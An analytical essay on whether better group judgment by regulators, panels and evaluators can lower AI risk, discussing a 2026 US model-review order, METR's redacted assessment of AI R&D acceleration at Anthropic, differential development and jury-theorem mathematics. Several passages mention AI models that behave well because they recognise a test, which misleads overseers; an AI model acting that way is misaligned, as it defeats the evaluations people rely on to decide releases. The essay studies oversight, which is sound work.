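# Can Better Human Collective Judgment Reduce the Risk from Advanced AI?

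## The proposal and the terms needed to assess it

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks think that one way to make advanced AI less dangerous is to help groups of people reason, forecast and make decisions better together. They mean the groups that decide what happens to AI systems, such as regulators, company boards, legislatures and expert panels. AI systems are improving faster than most of these groups, so the researchers want society to invest in the groups' collective judgment to keep people competent to supervise AI as it advances.

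### A few weeks to decide about a model

The investment would have to improve decisions such as those a regulator makes under a deadline. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told US agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable new models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model falls under the scheme, based on classified tests of its hacking ability. The order explicitly gives the government no power to license releases.

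Liu (2026) explains in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the review period was kept to 30 days because a longer wait might slow American innovation. An earlier draft, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, allowed 90 days. Even for that draft, they called it an open question whether the government's testing centre had the resources to keep up, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every review took the full 30 days, the centre would be reviewing about two models at any time.

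The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which made them unavailable to the public, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. About 20 vetted partners had access until the department cleared a wide release in early July, after some weeks of testing, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

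Officials in that position have test results, which show what a model did when the testers tried it but are weak evidence of what a determined attacker will get out of it after six months of practice. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model, intelligence agencies know what attackers can already do without it, and the people who run hospitals and power grids know how long a software patch takes to install. Nobody knows all of this, but the officials still have to decide "yes", "no" or "not yet", and a mistake in either direction can do serious harm.

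Collective judgment means the beliefs and decisions a group reaches by combining what its members know, whether by vote, average, market, discussion or procedure. A review panel exercises it when members separately estimate the chance of serious misuse and a clerk averages their estimates. So does a committee that argues until one side gives up. The term covers bad judgment as well as good, so it includes a committee that defers to its most senior member and makes poor use of what the others know.

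Oversight means people's ability to find out what an AI system or its developer is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and act on that judgment. Better collective judgment helps mostly with the judging. It can help a little with finding out, since a group that reasons well will choose better tests, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model the developer keeps private or the power to stop a release. In the summer of 2026, the executive order offered access, while export controls provided the power to take a model off the market. The Center for American Progress objects that the two together amount to licensing without a law from Congress. Secrecy also makes judgment harder, because outside experts can't correct a procedure they haven't seen. The agencies finished their review framework in August, but in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models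 it covered.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal draws partly on the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that safeguards arrive first. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He reasoned that bans probably won't fully stop commercially valuable technologies, but that people can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. His list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence as well as some that could make people "smarter individually and collectively". This helps show why well-informed people disagree about what counts as protective, a disagreement Nielsen (2024) notes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

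Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, shifted attention from inventions to groups. Pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI have little in common as physical threats, but in each case the outcome depends on how well governments, scientists and publics work together. Yang and Sandberg use the word "infrastructure" for anything that helps across many such scenarios. They compare it to a tightrope walker's balancing pole, which makes a fall less likely whatever the push, so that one need not study every gust of wind. The pole here is collective intelligence, a group's ability to perform well on a wide variety of tasks. The central problem is how to process information scattered across many people, which is close to the regulator's problem.

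They contrast this with the more usual approach, which treats catastrophic risk as a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. They argue that this model assumes a few types of agent with fixed rules, and that it focuses on how groups fail rather than how they come to outperform their members. They even treat conflicting aims as a resource. For example, each fish in a school prefers its own direction, but the school responds to a wider stretch of water than any single fish can sense.

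This analogy is weaker for AI than they suggest. Every fish gains when the school avoids a predator, whereas two companies racing to release a model each give something up by waiting. Pooling what the companies know about the danger might make both more worried, but it doesn't remove the temptation to go ahead.

Most of the methods that Yang and Sandberg review need no AI. They include forecasting tournaments, prediction markets (where people bet on events and the prices reveal a joint estimate), and teams whose members take roughly equal turns to speak. One example is a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found all ten within nine hours, using a scheme that rewarded people for finding balloons and for recruiting others likely to find them. This is an impressive result on a task whose answers are easy to check. Yang and Sandberg concede that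 most of the research comes from routine settings such as brainstorming and medical diagnosis, and that researchers have not yet established whether the same factors help in urgent, high-stakes ones.

Their paper treats AI as one hazard among several and takes no position on what people working on AI safety should do first. Raymond Douglas (2025) takes one in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. Douglas starts from the observation that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if humanity ends it, the cause will be some failure of collective action, of steering institutions, or of general understanding. Douglas then supposes that a society above some threshold of competence, possibly a high one, can largely eliminate the catastrophes it might inflict on itself, and argues that the same AI progress that raises the danger should supply far stronger means of coordinating and deciding.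 Douglas concludes that a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination should be a core strategy, "potentially as an even higher priority than technical alignment", which is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

The plan is attractive in practice because people can build useful tools without anyone's permission, small gains are worth having, and progress tends to make further progress easier. Douglas thinks that with enough progress, society could avoid the alignment problem for as long as necessary, presumably because a society that coordinated well enough could wait. Douglas also lists difficulties, but the post gives too little weight to the fact that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for medical advances in time to save themselves or their families. Because they haven't made a reasoning error, better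 reasoning may not change their minds.

Readers questioned most of the steps. One replied that the opening observation leaves out ignorance, since humanity might set off something fatal that nobody understood in time, however well everyone was cooperating. Douglas admitted to having glossed over a good deal there. Another doubted that any threshold of lasting safety exists, and Douglas proposed a weaker goal, a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems as they come up. Douglas agreed that the plan fails if AI goes very quickly from roughly its present abilities to far beyond human ones. Douglas concluded in the discussion that raising society's competence would be very hard, though not obviously harder than the technical work of aligning powerful AI, and that the two were "likely complementary", which is a much milder claim than the one the post makes about priority.

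### Three versions of the strategy

People who favour "better collective judgment" can have quite different programmes in mind, depending on who does the reasoning.

In the human-only version, institutions adopt better procedures without using AI. A ministry might first collect independent written estimates instead of settling questions in an open meeting. It might also track the accuracy of its officials' forecasts and give more weight to officials with good records. Yang and Sandberg's summary of the research mostly supports this version. It doesn't require anyone to trust an AI system, but its gains are limited by human ability, and progress in AI does not raise that limit.

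In the AI-aided version, AI systems gather evidence, make forecasts, summarise disagreements or look for a bargain, and people still reach the verdict. Douglas mainly has this version in mind, as do the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the research group Forethought. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from 80,000 Hours, encourages people to work on such tools but warns that the area is immature. Forethought has sketched tools ranging from source-tracing to automated negotiation. The great advantage over procedures alone is that the help improves as AI improves. But overseers come to depend on systems of the same general kind as those they are supposed to check. The line between this version and the human-only one is also blurry. One of Douglas's readers thought the most successful recent example was probably Community Notes, which attaches context to misleading posts on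 the social network X and runs on fairly simple algorithms.

In the AI-run version, institutions hand most of the reasoning to AI, and people set the aims or sign off on the results. One difficulty came up in an exchange under Douglas's post about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, when a reader mentioned a future AI that could automate the Fed. Douglas answered that aligning such an AI would only partly avoid the problem of keeping institutions in line, because it moves the problem to whatever the AI answers to. If the AI answers to an institution, the original problem is back, and if it answers to some aggregate of human preferences, its builders face a different hard problem. The reader replied that the Fed basically follows its goal of high employment and stable prices within legal and ethical bounds, and that if someone built an AI that replaced the Fed and behaved as well, people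 would say its builders had solved alignment.

The AI-run version can't substitute for technical alignment, because it requires alignment to have already succeeded. It also stretches the word "oversight", which refers to people's ability to find things out, judge them and act. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has mostly lost that ability, even if the recommendations are excellent.

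### Six premises

Whichever version its supporters prefer, the argument for investing in collective judgment as protection against AI risk needs six premises.

1. Failures of collective judgment are a main source of AI risk. If disaster would come mostly from technical facts that no group could have uncovered in time, or from people who see the danger and accept it, the strategy treats the wrong cause.
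2. Group judgment can be raised by a useful amount. Some method has to beat what competent institutions already do, by enough to change decisions.
3. The gains hold on the hard, hard-to-check questions that oversight poses. A balloon over a field is there for anyone to see. Whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test is another matter.
4. People with those gains stay competent as AI improves. A regulator who can assess this year's model may be lost with a model three years on.
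5. The gains help safety more than they speed up danger. An AI company that reasons better as a group may also build powerful systems sooner.
6. They can be in place in time. Institutions have to adopt the methods, and heed them, before the decisions that matter most.

The executive order's history partly supports the first premise but also complicates it. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe how the White House called off the signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony, on a day when a former adviser had telephoned the president with objections. They blame the lack of a settled process for working through disagreements about frontier AI, and the episode looks like poor collective judgment. But the president's stated reason was that the order might hinder America's lead over China. That is partly a forecast, which a better process could have tested, and partly a preference about which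 risks to run. The episode also bears on the sixth premise, because a more accurate estimate would not have helped a decision-maker who had no obligation to look at it.

The strategy is viable only if a single method satisfies all six premises in the institutions that oversee AI. Separate findings that forecasting tournaments raise accuracy, that specialist panels cope with hard questions, and that officials adopt chatbots quickly would not show this, because they concern different methods. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the premises were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 percent. But the premises are not independent, since a method that works on harder questions is also more likely to keep working as AI improves. They can also be partly true, and a partly true premise can still give the strategy some value.

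How strongly the premises must hold depends on whether better judgment is meant to be a sufficient strategy or a useful complement. A sufficient strategy would reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level even if technical alignment went badly. Douglas's idea of sidestepping the alignment problem is an example. This strategy needs every premise to hold at close to full strength. The fourth would have to hold for as long as AI keeps improving, or until society chose to stop the improvement, and the overseers would also need access and legal power.

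A complement has to meet a lower standard, which is to reduce risk, alongside technical work and law, by more than the same money and people would achieve elsewhere. A regulator who caught one in ten of the dangerous releases that would otherwise have slipped through would meet the first part of that standard by reducing risk, but would be far from sufficient. A complement can help even if the first premise is only partly true and the fourth holds for only a few years, provided the decisions made in those years matter. The fifth premise still matters for a complement, because if better group reasoning speeds up dangerous AI by more than it improves the safeguards, even a modest amount of it makes things slightly worse.

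## Whether better judgment would lower AI risk more than it speeds AI up

The case for investing in collective judgment starts from the claim that bad collective judgment is a main source of AI risk. Douglas supports this claim by arguing that a self-inflicted catastrophe nobody wanted must come from failures of coordination, steering or understanding. That is hard to dispute, partly because the categories are so wide that almost any such catastrophe fits into one of them. The reader who raised ignorance as a missing cause also listed carelessness, slow communication and ethical confusion, and complained that "general epistemics" would have to cover them all. Douglas admitted being confused about how to divide up the subject, but thought it contained something narrower than getting better at everything.

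Forecasting practice and better panel procedures can't prevent every failure of "understanding". Anyone deciding what to fund needs to know which ones they could prevent, because the premise is useful only if those failures account for a large share of the risk.

Better collective judgment probably couldn't prevent some failures caused by incentives, such as a race between companies that each lose something by waiting. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a group can combine only what its members know. Sometimes nobody has the needed knowledge. Averaging the opinions of every physician in Europe in 1840 would not have produced the germ theory of disease, and averaging opinions about whether a training method makes models deceptive won't replace experiments that test it.

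Supporters can answer that groups also write the rules. A legislature that understood the race between companies could make them liable for damage or force them to disclose what they know, and a research funder with good judgment would have paid for the missing experiments earlier. This answer has some merit, and it is presumably why Douglas includes institutional steering. But the legislature has to see the problem, agree on a remedy, and impose it on companies that profit from the present rules, and better reasoning helps most with the first of these steps.

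### What METR could and couldn't find out

A dispute in late 2026 shows how these causes mix. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance too fast for its overseers to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

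METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published version, and the evaluators disclosed that it had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

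The main difficulty for people outside Anthropic was access to information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and no method of pooling outsiders' opinions would have recovered those scores. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. That split would have been very useful to a regulator, and nobody can estimate it well from outside the company.

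Incentives explain much of the lack of access. Anthropic said that the redacted details could speed up other developers. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that this reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne seems right to distinguish publishing a document from showing it to a committee in confidence, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. In the United States, Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress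 subpoena the company. Both remedies depend more on legal power than on skill at weighing evidence.

The evaluators had incentives too. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Once METR had access, judging the evidence became the harder part, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous, and that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up in AI progress came from AI. In METR's main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of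 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment faster must still wait for the training run.

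Structured group judgment is designed for problems like this, where the indicators are noisy, the experts disagree, and there is no known right answer to check against. But some of the errors were more basic. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question design and framing, which a company can fix without revealing any secrets.

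What happened in August is harder to classify. Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have chosen the public wording after an honest reading of ambiguous numbers, or because it preferred the less alarming phrase.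 Better group procedures would help in the first case but do little in the second.

Outsiders also made forecasting errors. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, even though the companies had been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their work. Public information could therefore have prevented some of the surprise in November.

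In this case, the first premise is partly true. Better judgment would have improved the survey and the forecasts, and might have narrowed the range around the central estimate, but it would not have restored the redacted evidence. It would also have helped most among the few people allowed to see that evidence, which is a reason to invest in evaluators with access before the reasoning of the general public.

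### What makes an investment differential

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions also raises a problem for the fifth premise, that better judgment would improve safety more than it speeds up dangerous AI development. If the company is right, the details that would let a committee check METR's work would also help a rival build models faster. Methods of reasoning have the same drawback, because they help anyone who adopts them.

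Differential technological development offers a test of whether better judgment would lower AI risk on balance. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In the passage that Nielsen reproduces, Bostrom adds that a development which helps offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it is made by a country "we identify as responsible", which then gains an advantage over potential enemies. By this standard, a method that makes every group reason 10 percent better is neutral at first sight. It counts as protective only if it helps some activities more than others or reaches some groups before others.

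In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this means work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that people can build safe superhuman AI before any other kind. The wider term suits collective judgment better, since a way of running a committee is not really a technology. But know-how spreads more easily than hardware. A rival can copy a better committee procedure from a published paper but would have to build its own missile shield.

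Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, begin with climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to limit the damage from older ones. They generalise this to three ways one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as when engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky technology, and a substitute provides similar benefits at less risk. A better regulator is closest to a defensive technology, since better review does not itself change the model. The approach is practical only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

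Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. This knowledge was clearly differential, because knowing how to hold a wall mostly helps defenders. Better judgment, such as skill at combining scouts' reports into a good estimate of the enemy's strength, would help the besieging general as much as the city.

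Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies in this way over the long run. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces are a closer parallel to collective judgment. Some people told Nielsen these were obviously defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others said they were obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence or dominate individuals. Nielsen also objects to Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between new weapons and the defences against them, because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders.

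Nielsen advises regularly re-evaluating whether a line of work is protective, using independent assessments from diverse sources and perhaps prediction markets. Applying this advice to work on collective judgment is slightly circular, because society would need good collective judgment to tell whether its investment was helping. The advice can still work as long as existing institutions are good enough to notice large mistakes.

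### Who else gets the benefit

The dual-use objection is that the people who create the danger can use better reasoning at least as well as the people who guard against it. AI companies are the most worrying case. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments once didn't seem worth the day or two needed to set them up, and that researchers with AI assistance now test many more ideas. As experiments become easier to run, choosing the right ones becomes a larger part of the remaining difficulty. A forecasting method that identified promising training runs would then directly speed up the development of more capable models, even if its inventors meant it for regulators. Companies also learn from their forecasts faster than regulators do. They can find out in weeks whether a training run did what they predicted, while a regulator who blocks a release may never find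 out what would have happened.

Militaries would gain too. A general staff with better forecasts might avoid a war it would otherwise have blundered into, or might plan a surprise attack more competently. Political factions pose a similar problem. A reader of Douglas's post asked why success wouldn't produce a few well-coordinated, internally peaceful factions that see most things clearly but are each badly wrong about something important and in conflict with one another. One faction might also use superior tools to take power. In both cases, coordination improves within groups but not between them, which is where a race between AI developers requires it.

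Another reader cited the internet as a warning. Someone who heard it described in 1980 might well have predicted unprecedented coordination and sensible decisions, but it made matters both better and worse. A third reader remembered early online communities as surprisingly cooperative, and dated their decline to when Facebook began to optimise for engagement and learned that anger produced it. If this is even roughly right, a tool's effect on collective judgment can reverse after people have adopted it, when the company running it changes what it optimises for.

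One good reply from defenders of the strategy is that better forecasting may help governments more than AI companies. The companies have billions of dollars at stake and can hire almost anyone, so they already pay for good reasoning, and a publicly funded improvement may add little to what they would have done anyway. A ministry that keeps no record of its officials' forecasts has a lot of room to improve. This reply seems plausible for simple procedures, which a company could have adopted years ago, but it is less convincing for new AI tools, which nobody has yet.

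Another reply is to choose methods that lower risk much more than they speed up AI, and verification is the clearest example. If inspectors could confirm how a company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety without learning how it trains its models, that would help with the check Anthropic dropped and teach a competitor very little about building a better model. Verification also changes incentives, which better reasoning alone does not. White points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs some way to confirm that they have.

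Tools for shared knowledge and agreement work in a similar way. From a public register of AI incidents, every company and government can learn about a danger and know that the others have learned about it too, which makes a joint response easier to propose. A procedure for finding a bargain that several parties can accept is of little use to a party that intends to act alone. These tools can still be misused, since an alliance could use them to agree on terms for an attack, and companies could use a bargaining tool to fix prices. But they address conflicts between groups that ordinary improvements in reasoning leave in place, and they help a single company less with its research than a general-purpose forecasting tool would.

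A weaker reply is that better judgment inside AI companies would improve their safety decisions along with their research. It probably would, since staff who forecast well should be better at predicting which release will go wrong. But a company collects most of the profit from faster research and would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so there is no reason to expect it to apply better judgment equally to research and safety.

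### Twenty invented decisions

Faster AI development could cancel a gain in judgment. Suppose, hypothetically, that society faces 20 critical decisions about AI, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a fatal error. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. If better judgment halves the error rate to 1 percent, the chance rises to about 82 percent. But if the same improvement also speeds up development enough to double the number of decisions, the chance falls back to about 67 percent.

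In general, with *n* decisions and an error rate of *p*, the chance of survival is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the error rate is small, this chance depends almost entirely on *p* times *n*, the expected number of fatal errors if decisions continued after the first one. That number is 0.4 at the start, 0.2 after the improvement, and 0.4 again once the number of decisions doubles. Better judgment therefore improves the chance of survival as long as it reduces the error rate by a larger factor than it increases the number of decisions.

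The METR case suggests a less generous calculation, because judgment was only part of the problem there. Suppose half of each 2 percent risk comes from bad judgment and half from secrecy and incentives. Halving the part due to judgment would then lower each risk only to 1.5 percent.

| Chance of fatal error per decision | Number of decisions | Chance of surviving all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 67% |
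| 1% | 20 | 82% |
| 1% | 40 | 67% |
| 1.5% | 20 | 74% |
| 1.5% | 27 | just under 67% |
| 1.5% | 40 | 55% |

In this version, increasing the number of decisions from 20 to 27 is enough to cancel the gain, and doubling it makes things considerably worse than if nobody had invested in judgment. So the smaller the share of the risk that comes from bad judgment, the less acceleration it takes to make the investment harmful.

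However, faster development might not add decisions. If there are 20 stages between today's systems and some safer state, speeding up leaves the same 20 decisions with less time for each, which would push the error rate back up. If the danger lasts until some outside event, such as a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, faster development does add risky decisions before then. The estimate also depends on the decisions being independent. If a single mistaken belief would decide all 20 outcomes, the chance of survival is closer to 98 percent, and adding more decisions of the same kind hardly changes it.

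Better procedures in a ministry also seem unlikely to double the pace of AI development. Companies already have their own reasons to hurry, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. The fifth premise seems fairly likely to hold for the human-only version of the strategy, which is aimed at regulators and independent evaluators.

The AI-aided version is more doubtful, because the companies that build the most capable reasoning tools get them first. Brinsa observes that a company can already be using a model to help develop its successor while public information covers only models up to the previous generation. Differential technological development depends on protective uses arriving first, but here the default order is the reverse. The kind of early access that the June 2026 executive order offers US agencies would narrow the gap if officials could use the new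 models for their own analysis as well as test them.

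## How combining judgments improves accuracy, and what limits it

The calculation with 20 decisions assumed that better judgment could halve the error rate. Whether a real group could do that depends on how much its members' mistakes differ, because groups are more accurate than their members mainly when different mistakes cancel out. If one official overestimates a danger and another underestimates it, their average is closer to the truth than the worse of the two estimates, and often closer than both. But mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel, so they limit how accurate a group can become by adding members.

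### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result on this subject in 1785. The modern version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, the Condorcet jury theorem states that the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.)

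If 11 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least 6 of them are right. Each vote is like the toss of a coin that lands on the correct side 60 percent of the time, and the more tosses there are, the less often the wrong side comes out ahead. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and a bigger group would do even worse.

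Combining judgments makes a small group much more accurate only if its members are already fairly accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80 percent accuracy with 17 voters if each is right 60 percent of the time. At 55 percent it takes 71 voters, and at 51 percent, 1,771.

Differences in ability can also make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose an expert who is right 90 percent of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60 percent of the time. Even if all three judge independently, their majority is right only 79 percent of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The group could defer to the expert, but to identify that person it would need some record of who has been right before.

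### When everyone reads the same evidence

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because their votes still have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even the heat or noise in a room.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) works out what happens when the common cause is the evidence itself. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong as well. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not change what you expect from the eleventh juror.

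In their model, adding jurors corrects misreadings of the evidence but doesn't fix misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading, meaning that an ideal interpreter would draw the right conclusion from it. Suppose that the test results for an AI model point to the right answer 80 percent of the time, and that each member of a review panel interprets such results correctly 70 percent of the time. One member is right 62 percent of the time, including cases where they reach the right answer by misreading misleading results. A majority of 11 members is right about 75 percent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 80 percent. An AI model that behaves well because it has recognised a test produces misleading evidence of this kind, and good interpreters are more likely than bad ones to be misled by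 it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a fundamental tension between two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem: that votes are independent, and that voters are competent, meaning right more often than not. Votes may well be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed, but then the competence assumption fails. People might be right more often than not across all the cases they judge, but not across those where a lying witness seems honest. The more facts one holds fixed to make the votes independent, the more likely it is that some combinations of those facts will fool most voters. The entry also describes a later theorem that avoids this tension by assuming only that voters face easy cases at least as often as comparably hard ones. Under that theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the chance that the facts favour the truth, plus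 half the chance that the facts favour neither side.

New evidence can raise the limit on a group's accuracy. If three laboratories tested an AI model by unrelated methods, and each was right 80 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. An agency with money for ten more people should therefore consider having them run a different test rather than read the results of the existing one. The gain disappears if something makes all the tests fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several doctors testing for a virus in a patient whose physiology may make every test unreliable. An AI model that can detect tests of any kind would cause a similar problem for the three laboratories.

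### Averaging estimates

Many questions call for a number, such as how many days attackers would need to turn a newly released model into a working weapon. Groups usually combine such estimates by averaging them, and the diversity prediction theorem describes the result:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

The variance here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true answer is 20 days and three analysts estimate 10, 16 and 40. Their average is 22, so the group's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 100, 16 and 400, which average 172. The estimates lie 12, 6 and 18 away from 22, which gives a variance of 168. Subtracting 168 from 172 gives 4, the group's squared error.

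The theorem is true of any set of numbers. Each analyst's error is the difference between the estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring and averaging these errors gives the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. The cross-terms vanish because differences from an average sum to zero. Since variance is never negative, the group's average can't have a larger squared error than the analysts have on average, but it can easily be less accurate than the best analyst.

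Seeking out disagreement does not necessarily make a group more accurate, even though the formula subtracts variance from the average individual error. Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that both terms depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the third analyst had said 70 instead of 40, the variance would have risen from 168 to 728, and the average individual error from 172 to 872. The group's squared error would then be 144 instead of 4, and two of the three analysts would have done better alone. In Romaniega's example, diversity more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. Variety helps when people are wrong in different directions, but nobody can tell whether they are from the spread of their answers.

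### Correlated errors and shared bias

The ceiling on a group's accuracy has a simple formula. Let each person's error have variance *s*², and let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same mistake. When one adds up the errors of *n* people, the variance of the total has two parts. There are *n* individual variances, which contribute *ns*², and there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people, which contribute *rs*² each on average. The group's average is the total divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by *n*²:

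variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero, but *r* does not change. At *r* = 0.3, the average of even an unlimited crowd's judgments has 30 percent of the variance of a single person's judgment. The table shows the remaining variance for other crowds.

| Average correlation | 1 person | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | Unlimited crowd |
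|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 28% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 44% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 68% | 64% | 60% | 60% |

When people's errors are correlated at *r* = 0.3, even an unlimited crowd is only slightly more accurate than three people whose errors are unrelated. No crowd at that correlation can halve the typical size of an error, which would require cutting the variance to a quarter. Ten people at *r* = 0.1 are more accurate than any number of people at *r* = 0.3. For most committees, then, replacing a few members with people who think differently and are about as accurate will improve accuracy more than doubling the committee's size.

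The formula leaves out bias, the average error that forecasters share. If a whole profession underestimates the speed of AI progress by ten months, its average forecast will be ten months too slow no matter how many members it includes. A group's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. Suppose each forecaster's errors have a variance of 400 and the shared bias is 10. One forecaster's expected squared error is then 400 + 100 = 500. Averaging an unlimited number of forecasters at *r* = 0.3 reduces the variance to 120, but the bias still adds 100, for a total of 220. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual proof that averages approach the truth assumes unbiased estimates, and it treats that assumption with suspicion.

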